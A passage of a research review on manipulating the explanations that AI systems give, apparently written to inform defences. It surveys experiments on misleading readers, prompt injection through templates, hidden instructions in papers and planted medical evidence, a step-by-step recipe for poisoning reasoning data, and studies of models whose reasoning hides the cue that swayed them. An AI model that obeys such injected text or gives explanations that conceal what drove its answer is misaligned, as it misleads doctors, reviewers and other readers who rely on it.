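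In the income and reoffending tasks, people's decisions changed but their reported trust did not. In the toxicity task, people reported significantly less trust than with LIME, but the effect on their decisions was marginal. This is a problem for the trust miscalibration gap, which relies on reported trust. An attack could change people's decisions even when the gap is near zero, and people who report less trust may not decide differently.

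### Describing the same biased classifier in different ways

An earlier experiment kept the model fixed and changed how it was explained. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a classifier should and should not use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. Nearly all the objections were to race and gender, and the most popular choices were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

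Next they generated three descriptions of this classifier, each a list of if-then rules. All three had high fidelity, meaning their rules correctly predicted the classifier's decisions in 97% to 99% of held-out cases. Forty-one of the students each saw either one description or the classifier's actual rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

Of those who saw the actual rules, 9.1% said they trusted the model, as did 10% of those who saw a description that included race, gender and the two popular facts. When the description left out race and gender, 70% trusted the model, and when it also included the two popular facts, 88% did. Only about ten people saw each version, so one person's answer moves a percentage by around ten points. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 10% and 70% is much less likely to be.

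The deception works because other facts can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a description with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose two facts about a person, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The classifier labels a person "risky" when x₂ ≥ 0, although it should not use x₂. The description gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0, which is acceptable. The two rules agree on every case, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal the difference. In real data the match is only approximate, but here it was close enough to reach 98% fidelity.

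This is evidence about whether people will approve a system, not whether they will accept a single answer, because the students saw a summary of the whole model and had no individual case to decide. The closest LLM equivalent is probably a product's general description of the factors its recommendations take into account, which a hospital might read before buying the product. The experiment also shows that leaving information out of an explanation can strongly affect whether readers trust the system.

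### Adding a reason to a wrong label

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on LLM text that is closer to the threat model. Each of the 1,192 participants judged 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements. They first rated a statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict on it and could revise the rating. Half the participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while the others also saw a reason. About half the verdicts each person saw were deceptive, meaning they called a false statement true or a true one false.

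GPT-3, a much older model than those in current products, generated the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because…". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive reason was that the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign. The researchers chose honest and deceptive reasons that did not differ in length, sentiment, subjectivity or reading level.

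Danry and colleagues report that wrong labels increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more when the labels came with reasons. Unlike Fan and colleagues' comparison, this one holds the wrong answer fixed. But it compares an explanation with no explanation, whereas an attacker in the threat model alters an existing explanation. An ordinary explanation of the wrong label might have had as large an effect.

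The paper also claims that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. But the AI's label changed along with its explanation, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The rating scale may also favour deception, because honest explanations had less room to change people's minds if they started out roughly right. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who already rates a false headline at 1.5 can move only half a point when the AI correctly calls it false, but 3.5 points when the AI calls it true.

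One of the trivia items that the paper prints as an example is also wrong. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used this item as printed, people who believed the "deceptive" explanation became better informed. One bad item out of 28 would not overturn the result, and it does not affect the headlines, but it suggests that the fact-checking was less careful than the paper describes.

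The experiment also distinguished whether a reason was true from whether it was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the reason were true. The bus tour reason is invalid because an organisation can run a tour without announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". People found logically invalid explanations less credible, so they were paying some attention to the argument.

### Which readers are easier to mislead

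Fan and colleagues conclude that younger and less educated people are more vulnerable. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, a difference that was not significant, while the gap in older groups was between 0.48 and 1.07. The gap was 0.19 to 0.26 for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.51 to 0.59 for those with at least that degree.

The age and education differences may come from the same people. Of the 205 participants, 84 were under 25, and since the study recruited at a university, many of them were presumably students who had not finished a degree. The paper compares one trait at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of age from that of education. Its tests for these groups also treat each rating as independent, although one person gave up to 40 ratings, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

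Some of the groups are tiny. The gap of 1.07 for people aged 65 or over comes from about five participants. The 38 ratings from people with no familiarity with AI apparently all came from one person.

The paper also lists people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but its figures do not support this. Participants who strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.61 and right answers 5.78, the largest gap of any level of initial trust. They also rated wrong answers lower than people who only somewhat trusted AI did (4.80). This group, too, had about five people, so the study provides little evidence about them either way.

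Danry and colleagues studied individual differences in a larger sample. After the main task, participants took a short cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer to measure whether people stop to think. They also reported how much they trusted the AI. Neither a high score nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from deceptive explanations.

None of these four experiments tested practising professionals on advice in their own field. The law students came closest, since all said they knew something about bail decisions, and most still trusted the biased model when its description left out race and gender. However, they could not check the description against the model, whereas a doctor can compare an explanation with the patient. Fan and colleagues' participants were better at spotting errors when they relied on their own knowledge, which suggests that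 experts may be harder to mislead. But doctors presumably ask for help more often on hard cases, where their own knowledge is not enough. Fan and colleagues list the lack of domain experts among their study's limitations.

### Remedies that experiments have tried

One remedy is to let readers ask questions about the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of their law students an interactive tool that could describe the classifier in different ways, such as by showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among those who saw its actual rules. Six people are too few to establish much, but the effect is plausible because it is harder for an explanation to omit race when readers can ask about it.

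The tool's answers were honest, though. If a doctor asks an LLM assistant a follow-up question, the reply comes through the same pipeline as the first explanation, so an attacker who controls the system prompt or the relay can alter both. Follow-up questions would help more if they went to a separate system.

The evidence on warnings is less encouraging. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every participant beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw the misleading versions still trusted the model, so the warning was clearly not enough. The study cannot show whether it had a small effect, because there was no group without the warning.

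Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs in Danry and colleagues' experiment even though all the participants rated each statement before seeing the AI's advice. The slider for the revised rating started at their original answer, so keeping it took no effort. Deciding first should, in theory, make people use their own knowledge. It may have weakened the effect, but the experiment had no group that skipped the first rating for comparison. Deciding first would probably help most with easy questions, where people have a reasonable answer of their own to defend.

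Li and Yin also tried using manipulated explanations to improve people's decisions. They used the same method as in their attack, but aimed for the decision favoured by a statistical combination of human and AI judgement. The new scores were meant to lead people to accept the AI's prediction when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. Accuracy improved significantly in the income, reoffending and bias tasks, but did not improve in the toxicity task, where people already did well. Li and Yin recruited these participants separately from the comparison groups, so differences between the samples could explain some of the improvement, although the analysis adjusted for several of these differences.

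This defense gives the operator the same power to steer people that the attacker wants, and people noticed the helpful manipulation no more than the harmful one. An operator who shapes explanations this way also can no longer claim that they show how the model reached its answer.

### Remedies that remain proposals

Fan and colleagues propose several defenses but say they did not build or test them. Their most concrete suggestion is to check every citation and number in an explanation against a database, mark each as verified or unverifiable on the screen, and block explanations with too many unsupported claims. This targets the explanation style that seemed to help the attack most in their experiment. In the hospital example, it would catch an invented guideline that seemed to support a diagnosis of panic attack.

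The check would not catch a real guideline that does not apply to the patient. It would also miss the deletion of the knee operation from the paragraph, because a missing fact leaves nothing to check. If a relay alters the explanation after the check, the reader may see "verified" beside an unverified claim. The check therefore has to run after the last point an attacker can reach, and its result has to reach the screen by a separate path.

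A fixed template that requires step-by-step reasons in a standard order and forbids free rewording, for example, would remove some of the attacker's choices of style. Required fields could also help readers notice omissions, since a blank space beside "recent surgery" is easier to see than a missing sentence. But in Fan and colleagues' clinical scenario, the attacker edits the central templates, so a template protects the reader only if the hospital controls changes to it more strictly than changes to the rest of the prompt.

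They also suggest that explanations should state their uncertainty. This could work if the stated uncertainty came from a tested measure of how often the model is right. If the model writes it as part of the explanation, an attacker can write it too. Admitting uncertainty was one of the framings in the experiment, and a combination that used it had the third-highest score, +0.79. The other combinations show that this ranking is unreliable, but there is still no reason to assume that an explanation is honest because it admits uncertainty.

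Another proposal is to adapt the explanation to the risk, with stronger warnings on hard questions and in subjects where people have trusted wrong answers before. The operator would need to know which questions its own users find hard, and avoid showing so many warnings that people stop reading them.

Danry and colleagues recommend education, as do Li and Yin. Danry and colleagues want people to learn to recognise invalid arguments, since participants already found these less credible. This training would help against reasons like the bus tour, where the conclusion does not follow, but it would do little against a valid argument with a false premise. If a guideline really said that the patient's symptoms ruled out a blood clot, the doctor would be right to take it seriously, and she cannot tell by logic alone that someone made it up.

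## Experiments that change explanations through the prompt

In the experiments on readers, the researchers produced the manipulated explanations themselves. A real attacker has to get someone else's product to display them, and can do this by changing the model's prompt. The attacker can edit the system prompt or explanation template if they have access to the operator's configuration, or otherwise plant text in a document that the software may later retrieve.

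### Editing the template

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the hospital's template telling the model to present its reasons cautiously and stress what remains unknown. The software puts this line before every case. Nothing in the input distinguishes it from the hospital's own rules, so the model follows it too.

If the template is used only in a separate call for the explanation, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the diagnosis stays the same. When one call produces both parts, the new line can change the diagnosis too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large such changes can be. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under different reviewer instructions. With sample papers to illustrate each rating, the model gave 50% of papers an 8 out of 10. When told to review as the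 harshest member of a committee, it gave only 7% an 8 and 73% a 6. That instruction was about standards, so the ratings should have changed, but an attacker who wanted only harsher wording would probably find it difficult to keep the ratings the same.

### Planting text in a document

Someone who writes a referral letter cannot edit the template and can affect only cases where the software retrieves that letter. The letter could contain an instruction, such as a request to play down the knee operation, or only a false or slanted statement that the model takes as evidence. In a product that makes a single model call, either the instruction or the statement can change the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

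Planted evidence for the diagnosis the model would have given anyway makes that diagnosis more likely, so the answer stays the same and the explanation gains a reason. Evidence against that diagnosis can change the answer too. Planted evidence is therefore better suited to supporting a wrong answer than to casting doubt on a right one. An attacker who wants doctors to doubt a correct diagnosis would have to rely on tone and omissions.

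### Reviews of research papers

The best tests of planted instructions come from peer review, because researchers can score a review's rating (the answer) separately from its list of strengths and weaknesses (the explanation). The subject attracted attention after authors hid instructions to LLM reviewers in real manuscripts.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a hidden instruction at the start asking for only a positive review. A doctored font made the instruction look like ordinary text to people. For the papers each model had originally rated below 8, they counted how often the rating rose and how often the model listed fewer weaknesses. The ranges below cover the three conferences.

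| Model | Rating rose | Fewer weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 30–34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 38–41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10–20% | 34–38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 31–50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 21–36% |

At first sight, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show this attack, because the rating usually holds while the criticism softens. Subtracting the first column from the second at each conference shows that the list shrank without a rise in the rating in at least 16% to 27% of reviews for GPT-5.4 and at least 27% to 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the conference. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can keep roughly the same judgement and still write a less critical review.

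The study does not measure how often the list shrinks by chance. A model that lists five weaknesses on one run may well list four or six on the next. If fewer, the same and more were equally likely, a third of the lists would shrink without any attack, which is about the share the table shows for GPT-5.4. The researchers turned off random sampling, but they acknowledge that commercial services can still give slightly different results from run to run. Adding even a harmless sentence to a paper could also change the review.

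Their follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash strengthens this doubt. They tried five wordings of the instruction on papers from one conference. A wording that demanded the top rating raised every rating, and one that only asked for no negatives raised 37% of them. Yet the share of reviews with fewer weaknesses stayed between 28% and 37% for all five. If the instructions had been shortening the lists, that share should have varied more with the wording. The 50% that Gemini 3 Flash reached at another conference may include a real effect. A second run with a harmless sentence in the same place would have shown whether it does.

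Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that a general instruction had roughly the opposite effect of an explanation attack. Across 1,441 papers, it raised GPT-5-mini's average rating from about 6.9 to 7.2 but left the topics of its praise and criticism almost unchanged. They measured the change in topics by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For criticism, the divergence was 0.001 between the model's reviews with and without the instruction, compared with 0.043 between the model's reviews and human reviews.

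A more specific instruction, to mention only one weakness, had a much clearer effect on the text. GPT-5-mini listed a single weakness in 30% of reviews, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 81%. It would be odd for a model to stop at one weakness so often by chance. This is the best evidence that someone who controls only a document can change a model's explanation. But ratings aren't reported for this instruction, so it is unclear whether the answers stayed the same. A review with one weakness and a long list of strengths may well have come with a higher rating.

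*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small pilot in which GPT-4o did not follow a hidden request not to mention negatives. It gave the papers very high ratings both with and without the hidden text, which shows why comparison with an untouched paper is essential.

### An attack on justifications that counts only verdicts

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, propose an attack aimed specifically at explanations. In their set-up, an LLM judge compares two answers, A and B, picks the better one and gives its reasons. The attacker appends a string of text to B, and a search algorithm keeps altering the string to increase

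P(words of praise for B) − P(words of criticism for B) + P(the judge picks B)

The first two terms concern the justification, but the third rewards changing the verdict. To fit the threat model, the search would have to drop the third term and reject any string that changed the verdict.

On two small open models, the attack flipped the verdict in 15% and 17% of attempts. Random strings of the same length, a control that the peer review experiments lack, flipped it in 1% to 2%. A search aimed only at the verdict flipped it in 31% and 32%. But Maloyan and colleagues define success as a changed verdict and report no score for the justifications. In the roughly 84% of attempts that they count as failures, the judge may have praised B more warmly and still picked A, which is the kind of manipulation this report covers.

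### Medical advice and compliance documents

The most alarming success rates come from experiments in which the answer changes. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three cheap commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times per model with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. They put the injection in the patient's third message, as might happen if software between the patient and the model altered that message.

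In some scenarios, the injected text steered the model towards red ginseng or an opioid in terms that suited the patient's complaint. In the most dangerous scenarios, it supplied invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94%) and in 4 of 108 without. With an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 conversations.

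Lee and colleagues then tried a refined version on three larger models, to get them to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It worked in 5 of 5 attempts on GPT-5, 5 of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five attempts per model are very few, but the control runs produced no unsafe recommendations.

An attack counts as successful here if it changes the recommendation, so these figures do not measure explanation attacks. The study does show that planted evidence can reach the explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the injected content in their first reply and kept referring to it for all four turns. Models that repeat invented evidence for thalidomide in pregnancy would presumably also repeat invented evidence for a diagnosis they already favoured, and their answer would then stay the same, but the study did not test this.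 It also put the injected text in the patient's own message, and a model may well give less weight to text in a referral letter.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn source material into industrial paperwork, such as hazard classifications, inspection reports and summaries of suppliers' offers. They either hid the injected text in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The attack succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was 57% when the text was in the document and 73% when it was at the end of the prompt.

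What the attacker asked for made a large difference:

| Aim of the injected text | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replace true information with false | 45% | 100% |
| Leave out information | 5% | about 63% |
| Break the required format | 1% | 46% |
| Reveal confidential information | 2% | 40% |
| Override the instructions | 0% | 30% |

(The paper's averages imply the 63%.) Three small open models fared much worse, with average success rates between 84% and 90%.

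Of the five, leaving out information is the most like deleting the knee operation from the doctor's paragraph. But these documents have no separate answer and explanation. A false price or a missing hazard is an error in the output itself, so the trials cannot show whether a conclusion would have stayed the same.

The scoring may also overstate how often falsification succeeded. Watson and colleagues searched each output for text that would indicate a successful attack. In one example, Claude refused to change a quoted price to one cent, but its note about the refusal contained the false price. If the search looked only for that price, it counted the refusal as a success. The paper also names the Claude model inconsistently, as 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, and reports 3,000 trials although the design it describes would produce 4,500.

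### When the answer changes and the explanation omits the cause

Text in the prompt can also change the answer without being mentioned in the explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points in tests of this kind of bias. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the cue.

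Models that write long visible reasoning acknowledge hints more often, but still not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The hints included an answer placed in the question's metadata, which is somewhat like text hidden in a document.

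A sensible explanation that doesn't mention strange text may still have been affected by it. If 25% of affected explanations mention the cue, an auditor who reads one has a 75% chance of seeing no mention. If the same cue affects ten explanations, the chance that none mentions it falls to about 6% (0.75¹⁰), assuming they are independent. Reading many explanations could therefore expose an edited template, but reading one is a weak check on a single patient's letter. An attacker could also instruct the model not to mention the cue.

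The reliable check is to remove the suspect text, ask again and compare the answers. An explanation attack leaves the answers unchanged, so an auditor would also have to compare the explanations.

### How well models resist injected instructions

Newer models from the large American companies resist blunt instructions fairly well. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4, released by OpenAI in March 2026, raised its rating for 9.5% of low-scoring papers and gave only 1.8% of them a new rating of 8 or above. For GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, both figures were about 67%. Age does not fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, raised its rating for about three quarters of such papers.

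Some of this resistance comes from training a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over any that appear in the data. This training can help against a planted letter but not against an edited system prompt, because the attacker's line then has the highest priority.

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, argue that tests have overstated how well such training works. Earlier tests of SecAlign, one such method, checked whether the response began with the attacker's task, but a model can start properly and carry out the injected task later. When they searched the whole response, the attack succeeded 22% to 38% of the time. On a set of programming tasks, it succeeded 82% of the time with SecAlign and 83% without it. This problem is particularly relevant when the explanation follows the answer, because a model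 could give the right diagnosis in the first line and obey the injected instruction in the next paragraph, and a test of only the first line would count that as a successful defense.

Their own method, SONAR, cleans the input before the model reads it:

1. It splits the retrieved text into sentences.
2. A small language model scores how far each sentence supports or contradicts the user's request and the other sentences.
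3. SONAR marks the sentences that conflict most with the request.
4. It deletes those sentences and closely related neighbours, and passes on the rest.

The small model only produces scores, so an injection cannot make it carry out a task. Datta and colleagues report that SONAR cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and beat nine other defenses.

### Whether these defenses would notice a change of tone or evidence

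SONAR looks for sentences that do not belong with the task, such as one in the referral letter that orders the model to email the patient's records elsewhere. It would probably miss an invented guideline on panic attacks, because a doctor's assistant should read such guidelines. It might also miss a request to word the reasons cautiously, which could pass for ordinary advice. Consistent with this, Watson and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet almost never obeyed an open command to override its instructions but was much more vulnerable to false information, even allowing for the doubtful scoring. They suggest that a false correction resembles the corrections users make every day.

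Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, provide the strongest evidence that text can sway a model without commands or false claims. They studied Jev, a model that reads a case and returns only a probability, an option or a score. Earlier work they cite found that overt instructions steer only 1.8% of its decisions to the attacker's choice. Wang and colleagues instead added comments that reinterpreted the facts in the record or argued for a different reading of the question. A second LLM rejected any comment that added a fact, gave an order or claimed authority. The remaining comments flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions made by five other models.

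The 1.8% and the 34.7% are not strictly comparable. The 34.7% counts any wrong decision, and the attacker could add up to ten comments and query the model 100 times per case while watching its probabilities. Jev also writes no explanations, but if argument alone can change a decision this often, it can presumably change the wording of an explanation, which can shift without crossing a threshold. However, the same comments may also change the answer, which an attacker targeting only the explanation needs to avoid.

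Wang and colleagues propose a defense called the Provenance Gate, which has the model decide again without the comments from outsiders and keeps that second decision. It blocked every attack they tried. An operator could also generate explanations from trusted text only. This would suit a support ticket with comments from strangers, but it is less practical for a hospital, where the referral letter may be the only record of the operation.

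Other defenses monitor the model's actions, so they would not detect an attack that changes only its explanation. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven programs that connect LLMs to outside tools by hiding instructions in the tools' descriptions. Five of the seven did not check the descriptions. Some asked the user to approve each use of a tool, although the user sometimes had to scroll sideways to see the suspicious part. Such a request can stop a model from sending a file, but it would not appear when an attack changes only the explanation, because that involves no tool call.

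To catch such changes, an operator would need to monitor the explanations themselves. They could run a fixed set of test cases several times a day and track how often the explanations mention recent surgery, cite a guideline or express doubt. None of these experiments tried this, and variation between runs would hide small changes. The method should work best against an edited template, which affects every case, but it would miss a sentence added to one patient's letter.

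## Experiments that change explanations through training

An attacker who manipulates explanations through the prompt has to keep the planted text in the model's input, where an auditor may find it. Training puts the behaviour in the model's weights instead, so the hospital's own prompt and the doctor's own notes produce the altered explanation without any planted text. Fan and colleagues' clinical scenario does not establish whether training can change how a model explains its conclusions without also changing the conclusions.

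### Poisoned reasoning between a clean question and a clean answer

Developers who want a model to reason before it answers often fine-tune it on examples that contain a question, a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Suppose the hospital's supplier collects such examples from past cases. In a clean example, the question is the notes on the woman with sudden breathlessness, the reasoning covers her operation, pulse and calf, and the answer is "pulmonary embolism". An attacker could keep the question and answer but rewrite the reasoning to omit the operation and describe the evidence as weak.

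Fine-tuning on the poisoned example makes the model more likely to play down the evidence when it reasons about the question, and more likely to answer "pulmonary embolism" even after that reasoning. The second effect helps the attacker because altered reasoning can normally change the answer, and this kind of training makes the answer depend less on the reasoning.

Someone who reviews the data can check fairly quickly that the question looks like a real case and that the answer matches the confirmed diagnosis. The reasoning takes far longer to check. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives its typical length as 4,096 to 20,000 tokens. A malicious passage can also look like an ordinary detour. Developers accept false starts and detours in such data, according to the same paper, because reasoning that wanders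 before it reaches the right answer is still useful for training.

### Diverted reasoning with the answer mostly intact

Foerster and colleagues tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 clean examples from a public dataset and on poisoned examples of four similar problems. Each problem asks for the last three digits of a product, either the factorial x! (1 × 2 × … × x) or the product of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers.

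The poison linked the problems in a chain, from factorial to Fibonacci to Lucas to Mersenne. For each of the three links, the researchers made between 10 and 70 examples:

1. A clean model writes out its reasoning for the first problem.
2. The researchers cut this off after a few sentences.
3. They add a connector sentence, which claims that the problem is equivalent to the second one and proposes solving that instead.
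4. They append the complete reasoning for the second problem.
5. They keep the first problem's question and its correct answer.

The problem itself triggers the behaviour, however the user words it, so no special phrase is needed. The researchers then asked 400 questions, 100 for each problem, with values of x that were not in the training data. They counted the reasoning as diverted only if it ended on a different problem, and the answer as diverted only if it was recognisably about a different problem.

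| Poisoned examples per link | Reasoning diverted | Answers diverted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 20 | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67% |
| 30 | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
| 40 | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66% |
| 50 | 58% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 60 | 57.5% | 13% | 66.75% |
| 70 | 63.75% | 14% | 68% |

Foerster and colleagues wanted to change answers by changing the reasoning, so they treat the gap between 64% and 14% as a difficulty for the attacker. It is a success for an attacker who wants to change only the explanation. The gap means that in at least half of all responses, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem while the answer still addressed the right one. As the dose rose from 20 to 70 examples per link, the share of diverted reasoning rose sixfold and the share of correct answers barely moved. The closest figure to an unpoisoned baseline is the 73% of answers that were correct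 at the lowest dose, which diverted nothing. A drop of five points from there on 400 questions could be chance. This is direct evidence that training can change the visible text with little effect on the answers.

The column of correct answers slightly overstates the attack's success, though. When x is 15 or more, the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in 000, so a model that solved the wrong one would still give the right digits. The column of diverted answers isn't affected, because it depends on which problem the answer discusses.

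The effect was also weaker on two sets of coding problems, where the highest dose diverted 41% and 36% of the reasoning, and 9% and 8% of the answers. The 64% figure was partly due to a short nonsense marker that the researchers placed before each diverted passage. Without the marker, the figures were 50% for reasoning and 12% for answers.

The model more often recovered its answer by finishing the diverted reasoning and then starting afresh on the original problem in the answer section than by arguing its way back. Only 17 of 680 responses openly debated the mismatch. In one case, the question asked for the fewest intervals to remove from a list so that none overlapped, but the reasoning turned to the number of conference rooms needed for a set of meetings. The model went back to intervals in the answer section but miscounted, giving 3 instead of 2.

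Reasoning models write one special marker before their reasoning and another before their answer. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate the poisoned logic with the first marker and its normal logic with the second. They acknowledge that their training should, in principle, have taught the model to ignore the poisoned steps, because a correct answer always followed them.

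The doctor would therefore see the diverted text only if the product displays the visible reasoning. If it displays only the answer section, she would see a sound justification, and the attack would have no effect on her.

Diverting a mathematical explanation to another topic is also very different from framing it to persuade. Someone who asks about factorials and gets a page on Fibonacci numbers is more likely to be puzzled than persuaded. The attack might help someone who wants people to reject correct answers, but the study did not test it on human readers. In an appendix, Foerster and colleagues show how an extreme recommendation on immigration could be broken into four claims that each sound mild. This example is much closer to persuasive framing, but it is an illustration, not an experiment.

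A related attack changes the style of the reasoning instead of its subject. *BadThink* (2025) poisons the reasoning in fine-tuning examples by repeating it or having an LLM make it wordier. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, and then writes much longer reasoning. The attack is meant to make models overthink rather than to influence readers, though length could plausibly affect how careful an explanation seems.

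### When correct training answers do not protect later answers

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, also left the questions and answers in the training data clean, but they got a very different result. In most of their tests, they altered the reasoning in just 10 of 1,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on all 1,000. The ten were organic chemistry problems with correct answers, and an LLM had blended extra material into their reasoning, such as praise for an invented textbook called *The Organic Chemist*. The researchers then asked the trained model 100 questions of a kind absent from the training data, such as which books best explain a topic.

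| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Share of target questions |
|---|---|
| Recommend the invented textbook | 79% |
| Treat only benzene-like structures as aromatic | 43% |
| Recommend one company's VPN (a tool for private browsing) | 69% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its user | 22% |
| Use an unverified library in Python code | 98% |

(For the last row, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples.) The base model showed none of the first four behaviours.

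These are mostly changes to answers. A user who asks for a textbook and is given one that doesn't exist has received a bad answer, regardless of the explanation. A supplier therefore cannot assume that training a model on a dataset of correct answers will leave its answers unchanged.

The two studies' results probably differ because only Foerster and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to the same problems that later triggered the diversion. Each of their poisoned examples therefore also reinforced the right answer, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues had no training examples from the target tasks to keep the answers fixed. Chaudhari and colleagues' questions were also more open-ended, and it is presumably easier to shift a model towards one of several acceptable books than to change the last three digits of a number. Neither study tested these possible reasons directly.

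The success rates fit this account. Getting the model to mention a product, in this case a textbook, was much easier than getting it to state a false belief about chemistry. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false belief had to compete with correct information from earlier training. Getting an explanation to cite an extra source is more like getting the model to mention the textbook.

Each of the ten poisoned examples is a small explanation attack, since it gives a correct answer and supports it with a book that does not exist. A direct test would give the trained model new chemistry problems and count how often it cites the book and still answers correctly. The reported success rates are based on what the final response says on the target questions, so they don't measure this.

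The poisoned model also scored higher on two benchmarks than the model had before any training in reasoning. Its score rose from 78% to 88% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 39% to 51% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 990 clean examples presumably account for most of these gains, since the scores hardly changed with the share of poisoned data. Still, the gains give a supplier a good reason to keep using the dataset.

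### Steering tone and viewpoint

The earliest experiments of this kind poisoned instruction data, which pairs each request with a good response but includes no reasoning. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model respond to questions on a chosen topic as if someone had added a hidden instruction. They collected questions on the topic and instructed a stronger model to answer them in a subtly more negative way. They then removed that instruction and trained the target model on the questions and slanted responses.

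The share of negative responses about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40% when 52 of the 52,000 training examples were slanted. With 520 slanted examples, it reached 44.5%, and the share of negative responses rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. The quality of responses to general requests stayed about the same. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was harder to steer because the model had already been trained on so much text about it.

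They compared their method with AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues published the same year. AutoPoison also trains on responses written under a hidden instruction, but it uses ordinary requests from the dataset instead of requests about the target topic. With AutoPoison, 10.5%, 34.5% and 22% of responses on the three topics were negative. Slanted data therefore works better when it concerns the attacker's target topic. For a hospital, the attacker would poison examples about blood clots rather than medicine in general.

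These responses are open-ended discussions with no separate answer, so they cannot show whether a conclusion would have stayed fixed, though two details hint that it might have. First, the effect levelled off at about 1% poisoned data, which Yan and colleagues attribute partly to factual questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, where negativity would have been out of place. The slant therefore seems to have entered where the wording left room for it. Second, they also trained the model to insert a harmless extra line into Python programs. The line appeared in 40% of the programs, and the share of programs that passed their tests did not fall. But that share was only about 10% before the change, so this is weak evidence.

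The slant was not completely hidden. GPT-4 gave the Biden responses an average rating of 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. People may find the slant harder to spot, since the researchers who read the responses had difficulty identifying it without outside sources.

This method would suit a product where a separate model makes the decision, such as the bank whose LLM only writes the reasons for its lending decisions. Each of the LLM's training examples would contain a case, a fixed decision and a justification, so slanted justifications could change the tone of every letter the bank sends. Keeping the answer fixed would be simpler here than it was for Foerster and colleagues, but none of the experiments in this section used such a product.

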